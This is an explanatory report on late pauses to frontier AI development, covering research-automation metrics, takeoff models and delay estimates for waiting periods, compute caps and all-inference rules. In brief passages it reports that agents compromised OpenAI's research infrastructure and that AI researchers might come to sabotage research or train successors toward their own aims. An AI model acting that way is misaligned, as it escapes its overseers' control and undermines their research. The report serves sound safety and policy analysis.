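# Pausing AI development after AI has begun to automate AI research

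## What research automation is and what a pause would stop

A late pause is a halt to frontier AI development that starts after AI systems have begun to do a large share of the research behind their own successors. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time, and a few companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Public calls for a pause go back to 2023, when people at these companies still wrote nearly all the code and ran nearly all the experiments. Some current proposals would pause development only once research automation is well under way. Research automation means AI systems writing code, running experiments and proposing ideas, and it comes in degrees. The effect of a late pause depends on which of these activities it stops.

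### How a frontier model is made

Work on a new model begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of data, or a cheaper way to train. Researchers try each idea in small experiments, because a full-scale training run uses too many chips to serve as a test. The ideas that work go into the main run, which starts with a long phase called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Staff then test the model for abilities and dangers. Often the company's own employees start using it next, before the public can. This internal deployment matters a great deal for a pause, because a model can speed up research on its successor without ever being released to customers.

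OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's AI agents (models that carry out a task on their own, running code and checking the results) into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments and training, analysing results, and communicating them. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026. In January most of it was code. By August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. So the agents were doing much of the middle of the research process and very little of the early work of choosing problems.

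### The feedback loop

AI models improve through more compute and through algorithmic progress. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, study and run models. Algorithmic progress means better methods, data and code that get more capability from the same compute. Effective compute combines the two in one number. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, defines it in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) by comparing an earlier model with a later one. The growth in effective compute between them is how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier model's methods, given about three months to adapt those methods to the larger scale. If the later model used twice the compute, and its methods need only half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.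 A cap on chips would limit compute but leave algorithmic progress free to continue.

Automating AI research creates a feedback loop. A better model writes and debugs code faster, so researchers run more experiments each month and find more algorithmic improvements. Those improvements go into the next model, which speeds up the work again.

It is much less clear how strongly each turn of the loop speeds up the next, because AI has not sped up every part of research. METR (2026) considered a researcher who used to spend half the day coding and whose code output has risen eightfold. Under a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas), the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8, where 0.5 is the share of time originally spent coding. Other common formulas also gave more than 2. These estimates assume that the extra lines are as good and as terse as the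 old ones, and that AI gives no help outside coding. Even then, a researcher who produces 2.8 times as much does not make the company progress 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need chips, and faster researchers do not increase the supply of chips.

Forecasters mark the later stages of the loop with milestones. Those that recur in the literature on late pauses come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their model places this milestone at a certain level of effective compute, which they estimate from measurements such as how much AI already speeds up programmers. The later milestone, Top-expert-dominating AI, is an AI that beats top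 human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between the two milestones is the takeoff period.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, gives the company's own figures. As of May, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output as without AI, which the company suspects is also too high.

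The same report also gives results on research itself, which is harder to measure than code output, and these results weaken as the task gets more open-ended. In one test, models were told to make code that trains a small model run faster. Anthropic's best model of May 2025 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up, and by April 2026 the figure was about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another test, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety (whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one). They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

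To test Claude's research judgement, Anthropic asked it what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% in November 2025. But Anthropic reports in a footnote that at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The lower figure seems the better guide to whether Claude could replace a good researcher's judgement.

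Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 6 to 1 at Anthropic in August, though it counts only interactive agents and compares their hours with employees' hours. An hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, and over half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI describes its current system as a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

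None of these numbers measures how much faster the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to an outside measurement. A small METR team spent 11 weeks with internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted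 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

That one estimate changed many forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, so a year of progress at the old rate takes about seven months. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They put the probability of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

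Their methods give different dates. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. They have not worked out why the earlier model missed, and they published in a hurry. The forecast deserves to be taken seriously, but it depends more on METR's number than on any other input, and that number has a wide range.

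The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that an intelligence explosion does not follow from such data. He was responding to a chart in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's AI research AI does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the headline finding that Claude leads about a quarter of the work. Narayanan points to the top level of the scale, level 5, which stood at 0%. He sees delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating the whole process and making faster progress as separate achievements, none of which implies the next. He cites software teams, many of which now have AI write nearly all their code but still need people and ship only moderately faster. He expects humans to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify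 but still essential.

Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, try again), and that Claude is good at this kind of work. Even if Claude never acquires research taste, Anthropic argues, each human still steers far more work than before. METR's finding is relevant to one step of Narayanan's argument, since progress at Anthropic does appear to have sped up, at least on tasks with clear answers. The main disagreement is whether humans will then stop being the bottleneck, and the 2026 data do not settle it.

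### Partial automation and full self-improvement

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for the loop, shifted within a year. In June, Anthropic used it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said this had not happened. By September, Anthropic's chief executive was using it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for AI's growing ability to help build the next generation, which was already starting across the industry. He held this mainly responsible for much faster progress since the summer. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws with speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Today's automation is partial, since people still choose directions and judge results. Full self-improvement would need no human involvement, and Amodei wants the law to keep companies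 from reaching it unchecked.

A pause would take effect under different conditions depending on whether people are still part of the research loop. While they are, the speed of human review limits the pace of research, and Anthropic reports that code review has already become a bottleneck. Once they are not, Anthropic expects the pace to depend entirely on compute or on how quickly AI finds efficiencies.

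### What "pause" can mean

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says his "pacing" would not halt training. People who favour a pause can mean at least four things by it.

The mildest pause would stop only the release of new models to the public. The company would keep training them and using them internally, so the feedback loop would continue.

A halt to large training runs restricts AI development more. Anthropic has done a small version of this on its own by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). During such a halt, researchers can still test ideas at small scale and improve existing models, and they can use the better methods when the large run starts.

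Stopping capability research would close off that route too. It requires someone to separate work that makes models more capable from work that makes them safer, which is difficult when the same agents, and often the same experiments, serve both. A waiting period is a weaker, temporary version of this halt. It keeps only the newest model out of capability research for a set time, which is 14 days in the version Anthropic has adopted. Even this narrow rule needs careful drafting. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, shows that a wait can block public release, internal use or the training of later versions, and prefers to block only internal use, partly because a ban on further training would let unused algorithmic improvements accumulate.

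The most drastic version of a pause would limit a company's chips to inference, which means running finished models for paying users. The company could not run experiments, so most hands-on safety research would stop too, unless the rule made an exception.

Whatever form a pause takes, it matters what happens to the chips, because a halt limited to certain models or activities frees compute for others. On July 20, 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it uses for training. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while some other research resumed under tighter controls. On August 7, early evidence of dangerous hacking ability led it to restrict work on its Astra models. Over the following week, Astra's share of the chips in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed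 fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI cautiously interprets this as researchers finding other uses for compute they could no longer use on Astra. A week of data from one company is thin evidence, but the shift is unsurprising.

### A stretch of time

The record of 2025 and 2026 shows no single date when AI began to automate AI research. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few percent to over 80% in about fifteen months. OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in hours worked sometime after the start of June. Anthropic had defined an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written after METR saw a private version of that report, concluded that it was "plausible" the company's models of July 15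 had already crossed the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. But if reviewers with that much access can say no more than "plausible", a pause meant to start when automation begins will be hard to time.

The period of research automation runs from roughly 2025 to top-expert-dominating AI, and a late pause could come at any point in it. A halt in November 2026 would leave companies with AI that does most of the coding but makes few of the research decisions. A halt at Automated Coder, or well into the takeoff period, would leave them with considerably more capable AI, which would provide better tools for safety research but make mistakes more dangerous.

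Wherever a pause falls, some progress may continue. Existing models can still do research, systems already in use can still yield gains, ideas can still reach rivals, and chips can still arrive while training is stopped. The value of a pause also depends on its timing. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. That argument favours waiting only up to some point, which depends on how much safety a month of pause adds at each stage. Finally, developers have to keep to the pause. Anthropic would want several leading companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with a way to verify it and an agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the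 Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate.

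## How much delay each kind of halt buys

Halting one part of AI development leaves the other parts running, so the resulting delay can differ greatly from the length of the halt. By current estimates, a six-week halt to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, while a rule that keeps each new model out of research for 60 days would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by about four months. These estimates come from models of takeoff, most of which are versions of the AI Futures Project's model, and they depend on a disputed assumption about how much AI research needs chips.

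### Cutting compute tenfold

A variant of the AI Futures Project's model calculates how much longer a company would take to get from one capability milestone to the next if it lost 90% of its research compute overnight. In this scenario, the company spreads the loss evenly over the chips used for running experiments, running automated researchers and training the final models.

Capability in this model depends on effective compute, E, which grows whenever the company trains. Each day's addition is the training computation done that day, T, multiplied by the efficiency of the company's methods on that day, S:

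dE/dt = T × S

A better algorithm therefore raises the value of all training from then on, but does nothing for training that is already finished.

As a shortcut, most takeoff models multiply all the compute a company has ever spent on training by today's software efficiency. This is inaccurate when compute suddenly drops, because a modeller then has two bad options. Cutting the stock of past compute tenfold makes the company's best AI model ten times worse overnight. In reality the company still has that model and can keep training it and using it for research, so this option overestimates the slowdown. Leaving the stock alone and slowing only its growth underestimates the slowdown, because it treats each new algorithm as if it improved training runs that ended years ago. Capability then keeps rising at roughly the rate of software progress, and the cut slows progress by only about half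 or less. A real company has to spend compute on a new method before it gains anything from it, and after the cut it can do so at only a tenth of the old rate.

With the daily version, the growth rate of effective compute is T × S / E. On the day of the cut, T falls to a tenth while S and E are unchanged, so progress also falls to a tenth. Progress then partly recovers, because researchers keep improving the software and S now grows faster than E, which raises the ratio S / E. The ratio levels off once E grows as fast as S. From then on, the pace of software research determines the pace of AI progress.

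The recovery is only partial because software research has slowed too. With fewer experiments and fewer automated researchers, research effort falls, though probably by less than tenfold. There is also a subtler cost. A company with a tenth of the training compute needs more efficient software to reach any given capability, so by the time it gets there it has used up more of the easy ideas. If k is the factor by which research effort falls, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the overall slowdown N works out as

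N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If ideas never got harder to find, β would be 0 and the slowdown would equal the fall in research effort. If they got harder extremely fast, the slowdown would approach the full factor of 10. With β = 1, a fourfold fall in effort gives a slowdown equal to the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

Simulations that sample from the AI Futures Project's ranges for these parameters give a median slowdown of about 6 times, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The timing of the cut matters little. At the median parameter values, the slowdown is between 5.2 and about 6 at any capability level, and a cut two years before Automated Coder gives a median of about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about how fast software is improving now. The effect of experiment compute on software progress is another important input, but the estimate comes from a poll of AI researchers,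 which is weak evidence.

The model probably understates the slowdown, for two reasons. The factor of 6 assumes that both companies' compute stays constant after the milestone, but a company that kept buying chips would pull further ahead of the one whose compute was cut. The model also treats AI progress as one endless training run, whereas real companies sometimes have to start again from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the chips. Still, the cut only slows takeoff. A stretch that would take four months at constant compute would take about two years.

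### Delaying one training run

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run is much milder. Amodei disclosed it on November 30, 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his reasons in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He says Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation, and needed the time mainly to improve the new model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal it. He also says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls it "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

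Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks is a lot compared with a company's lead of a few months over its competitors, but it is a very small delay in the arrival of a dangerous model if nearly everything that produces such a model carries on. The delay may also help if Anthropic's security is better by the time there is a new model to steal, a benefit that no estimate of dates captures.

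Readers of StanislavKrym's post argued about whether this was a pause. Archimedes suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would use the time and chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would blow the whistle if so public a statement were a cover for racing ahead. RogerDearnaley pointed to other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders cannot settle this from the announcement. But if Lifland is roughly right, the answer hardly affects the delay, because even a sincere halt to pretraining adds only days.

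### Keeping new models out of research

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier acts directly on the feedback loop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it an experiment. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend it substantially.

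During a wait, research continues with the previous model, so the progress lost depends on how much worse that model is. If a company's newest model makes research 5% faster than its model from 60 days earlier did, using the older one for 60 days loses about three days of progress. If the newest model doubles the speed of research, the same wait loses 30 days, and the loss recurs in every later period for as long as models improve that quickly. The total delay can therefore be longer than the wait, and most of it comes late in takeoff.

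Lifland estimates the delay from both lengths of wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a different rule, which would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research.

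| Halt | Estimate by | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to a later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Lifland | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks (top-expert-dominating AI) |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | not given | 37 days (superintelligence) |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Lifland | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months (top-expert-dominating AI) |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | not given | 126 days (superintelligence) |
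| 15% cap on capability research | Larsen and Dean | not given | about a year (the intelligence explosion) |

The estimates for the waits agree fairly well, given that Gould and Bostock measure to a more distant milestone, but this is weak evidence because both sets of numbers come from the same family of models. Lifland stresses that his estimates are medians of wide distributions. He also assumes, generously by his own account, that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. A rule that covered only large new releases would let companies use many small improvements in their research without waiting.

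annawang has proposed a rule that comes close to Lifland's assumption. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model with an auditor, and could then use that version for nothing but safety testing until the wait was over. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as one version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Because training could continue during the wait, capability would keep growing while an older model did the research.

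Gould and Bostock attribute the short delay to this continuing research, since the best model already in use is only slightly behind the newest one. They point out that four months is well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped pacing would provide.

Häggström made a rougher calculation for the 14-day wait. If six more generations of Claude separate us from a model Anthropic can no longer control, and nothing progresses during each wait, the rule adds 6 × 14 = 84 days of delay. He meant this as a generous estimate. Both takeoff models give less than half that, because research continues during the waits. His objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. He also thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait whether or not its competitors do, which Anthropic has not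 offered to do.

Other reactions were less harsh. Lifland calls the 14-day commitment "non-negligible" and sees some value in it as a rehearsal, but wants a much longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions, but calls even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate".

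### Capping research compute

The 15% cap has the largest estimated effect of the rules in the table. The sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut provides a rough check on that estimate. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, so a 15% cap would cut that compute a little more than fourfold. If smaller cuts follow the same power law as the tenfold one, takeoff would be about three times slower. That is consistent with a one-year delay if takeoff would otherwise last about six months.

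Under a deployment lag, a company may do AI research only with models of at least a certain age. A cap on AI R&D compute has an immediate effect, whereas a lag has little effect until models are improving fast. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) gives this difference as a reason to combine them. The post rates caps as similar to lags or slightly better, but if one is clearly more feasible, it recommends pushing for that one.

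The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a nine-month lag. This would slow takeoff and delay the point at which the AI systems doing the research become able to sabotage it or train the next model to serve their own aims. The public would probably also get new models before the company could use them for its own research, which reverses the usual order. The lag would slow development most if takeoff turned out to be fast, so people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly might accept it because they would expect little slowdown.

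### Giving every chip to customers

At a cap of zero, capability research gets no chips. In a simple version described by the AI Futures Project, companies must spend 100% of their compute on inference for outside customers, and any chip not serving a customer sits idle. Companies keep their income and existing models but cannot train frontier models. The project treats this all-inference pause as a stopgap while a government prepares rules under which training can resume.

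The main advantage of this kind of halt is that it is easy to check. No experiments are running, so an auditor does not have to decide whether one counts as safety or capability research. The project thinks that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. It would prefer auditors with a privileged employee's access, who could confirm that the supposed customer work is real.

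That check matters because a company could disguise preparation for training as a service. An outside firm might pay to have a model generate training data or attempt thousands of practice tasks, then send the graded results back. The company might also save customers' conversations for later training. The project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers. It still expects two loopholes to remain. Companies could generate large amounts of data before the pause begins, and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

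The project proposes reserving some compute for safety experiments. Companies could use the reserved chips only for work whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions approved by auditors, so regulators would not have to separate safety work from capability work. If a company used the chips to make its models more capable, it would bear the whole cost and its competitors would share the benefit. The reserved share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and rise to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked.

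If companies have to publish the code they use in safety experiments, they will not want to use their best code, so we may learn less about the models that matter most.

With a 25% share for safety, the project would reserve 70% for customers and leave 5% for capability research. It assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% for capability research would, so this version is equivalent to a 90% minimum for customers. The tenfold-cut model shows how much progress can continue under restrictions roughly that severe.

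Even under the strict version, a company's researchers could keep developing ideas. Unless the rule forbade it, they could also pay for access to a competitor's model and have it design algorithms or write code to run after the pause. How much this kind of pause can delay progress depends on what researchers, human or automated, can achieve without experiments.

### Whether research can advance without experiments

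Economists analyse this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are research compute and cognitive labour (the work of human or automated researchers). If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and better thinking can make up for missing chips, for example through smaller or better-chosen experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. At an elasticity of 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

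Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more companies increased their compute per employee in response, the higher the estimated elasticity. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

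But frontier models also grew enormously over the same period, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to frontier size. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. By this measure, frontier experiments and labour are almost perfect complements.

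The estimates have opposite implications for whether AI that can fully replace human researchers could cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. With an elasticity above 1, algorithmic progress can become explosive if the gains from adding researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Earlier research found this possible, though the evidence was mixed. With an elasticity below 1, progress becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off the explosion.

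The gap is just as wide for the all-inference pause, according to their formula for research effort with compute and labour starting at equal weight. At an elasticity of 2.58, research effort without any experiments would still be about a third of its former level with the same labour, and about 32 times its former level with 100 times the labour. If the elasticity is below 1, effort without experiments is zero, however many automated researchers are at work.

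The third looks too high to believe, and the data don't support stretching the estimate that far, since none of the four companies ever had to work without experiments. The evidence for either number is thin, consisting of 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research as on training every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the frontier-experiments estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed. The higher estimate is also fragile. They describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but calculating the price of compute differently in one check lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to imply that compute and labor are complements.

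Neither estimate gives much reason to expect research to slow if a halt stops large training runs but lets experiments continue, which fits Lifland's estimate of a delay of two or three days. If labour can replace compute, automated researchers keep improving algorithms during the halt, and the company can apply the improvements when training restarts. If frontier experiments are the bottleneck, the halt may even speed research up. The frontier model stops growing, so the compute needed for a near-frontier experiment stops rising, and the chips meant for the large run can be used for more experiments.

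*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experiment compute is the only input that matters for algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, if compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of the length of task AI agents can complete also grows half as fast, and stopping all experiments would stop algorithmic progress immediately. In a comparison of models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single straight-line relationship on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the variation. This supports the link between training compute and task length, but it doesn't test the assumption that researchers can't make progress without experiments.

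The more recent evidence from Anthropic can be read both ways. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the company's current acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below 50%. Once AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for their experiments, so part of the acceleration that seems to come from AI comes from those chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Under this formula, cutting experiment compute tenfold while keeping labour unchanged slows software progress by a factor of 2.8, and ending all experiments stops it. He concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute.

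Anthropic's tests also give mixed evidence. The 52-fold speed-up of small-model training suggests that automated researchers can find some improvements with very little compute. But the agents' method for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to full-size ones, and such failures make frontier-scale experiments hard to replace. During an all-inference pause, automated researchers seem most likely to produce many candidate ideas without being able to tell which of them work at scale.

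The dispute also affects how the milder halts compare. In the AI Futures Project's model, experiment compute is the main bottleneck on research during takeoff, so cutting compute slows research a lot, while using a slightly older AI to do the research slows it only a little. If labour can replace compute more easily than in the model, a tenfold compute cut would slow takeoff by a factor of less than six, and a waiting period would delay companies more than Lifland and Gould and Bostock estimate.

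## What deployed models can still gain without new training

Even if research without experiments achieves little, people can still get more out of finished models during a pause without training new ones. They can let a model work longer on each task, write better software around it, train it slightly further, run it more cheaply, or use it to generate data for a later model. How much of this continues depends on what the pause prohibits.

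| Source of gain | Ban on large training runs | Ban on capability research | All-inference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities already in the weights | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| More inference per task | Continues | Continues | Continues for customers |
| Better software around the model | Continues | Depends on how the ban defines research | Continues outside the company |
| Light further training | Continues unless capped separately | Stops | Stops |
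| Cheaper serving | Continues | Depends on how the ban defines research | Continues, but without new models |
| Data for later training | Continues | Stops, but earlier data remain | Stops inside the company, but earlier data remain |

### Abilities already in the weights

A model's weights retain the benefit of its training data and methods, and the model can be run without repeating the training, so a pause preserves the capabilities that exist when it starts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A pause in August would therefore have left the company with a far better research tool than a pause in March. Some of the rise may have come from staff learning to delegate,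 but they would have kept that skill during a pause.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a cleaner measurement because it gave every model the same limit on inference, 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. None of the halts in the table would undo that improvement.

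### More inference per task

A model often does better if it can work for longer. When AISI raised the budget on its simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. On a separate set of narrower hacking tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On public software engineering tasks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. Some of a model's abilities therefore appear only in long enough attempts, so a company may not know how capable its model is when a pause begins.

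AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so these gains soon become expensive. They are also smaller than the gains from new models. In the network attack, ten times as much inference improved results by a factor of 1.6 at most, while eighteen months of new models improved them almost sixfold. Longer runs can still improve a deployed model's results during a pause, but they are a poor substitute for the new models that the pause would prevent.

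In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute to perform equally well. The paper also finds that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens, whereas AISI saw no such plateau in its simulated attacks. The tasks may explain the difference, since a 32-step attack gives a model more useful work to do than a short question does.

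Customers could still buy longer runs under any of the three halts, and an all-inference rule would make longer runs easier to buy. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, which leaves at most 36% for customers. If customers got all of the company's compute, they would have at least 2.8 times as much inference as before.

### Better software around the model

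An AI agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and controls how it acts. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a way for a model to improve its own harness without changing its weights. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups its failures by pattern. The same model then proposes small harness changes that might prevent those failures. Changes that pass a test go into the next version, and the cycle repeats.

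Improving a model's harness, the software around it, takes little time or compute. A search with the method in *Meta-Harness* (2026) finishes in a few hours, and other models can use the resulting harness, including stronger ones that come later. Improvements found during a halt would therefore also help the first model trained after it.

The measured gains are fairly large. *AutoSaddler* (2026) raised an agent's success rate from 53% to 62% on GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, and from 40% to 50% on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *MemoHarness* (2026) raised the score from 60% to 77% on a test of financial work, but only from 90% to 97% on a programming test where the original harness already solved most problems.

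The gains shrink on unfamiliar work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tuned a harness on three AI research tasks that involved optimising computer systems. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks, by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, and by 0.03 when a different model used the harness. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of research task. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites an evaluation of several such methods that found limited gains on new tasks, and warns that results look too good when the search for improvements and the final test share tasks. A company in a pause could probably make its agents much better at jobs it does often, with a smaller effect on their general ability.

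Whether a ban on capability research covers this work depends on how the ban is drafted. The most detailed draft treaty to halt AI development is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines the methods used to create frontier models broadly enough to include data generation and all kinds of training, but it leaves out methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting. A research ban that used this definition would therefore allow most harness work. An all-inference rule would stop a company from running the trials on its own chips, but *AutoSaddler* needed only about 1,000 attempts at tasks to reach its best accuracy in development, and any business customer could buy that many attempts and sell the improved harness.

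### Light further training

Some improvements require changing the weights. *WHALE* (2026) alternates short bursts of training with searches for a better harness. On question answering, mathematics and chess puzzles, the combination beat training alone, harness search alone and an earlier combined method by 4 to 24 percentage points. In mathematics, the harness search helped only after the weights had changed. The models were very small, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. A frontier model that has already had months of reinforcement learning would probably gain less.

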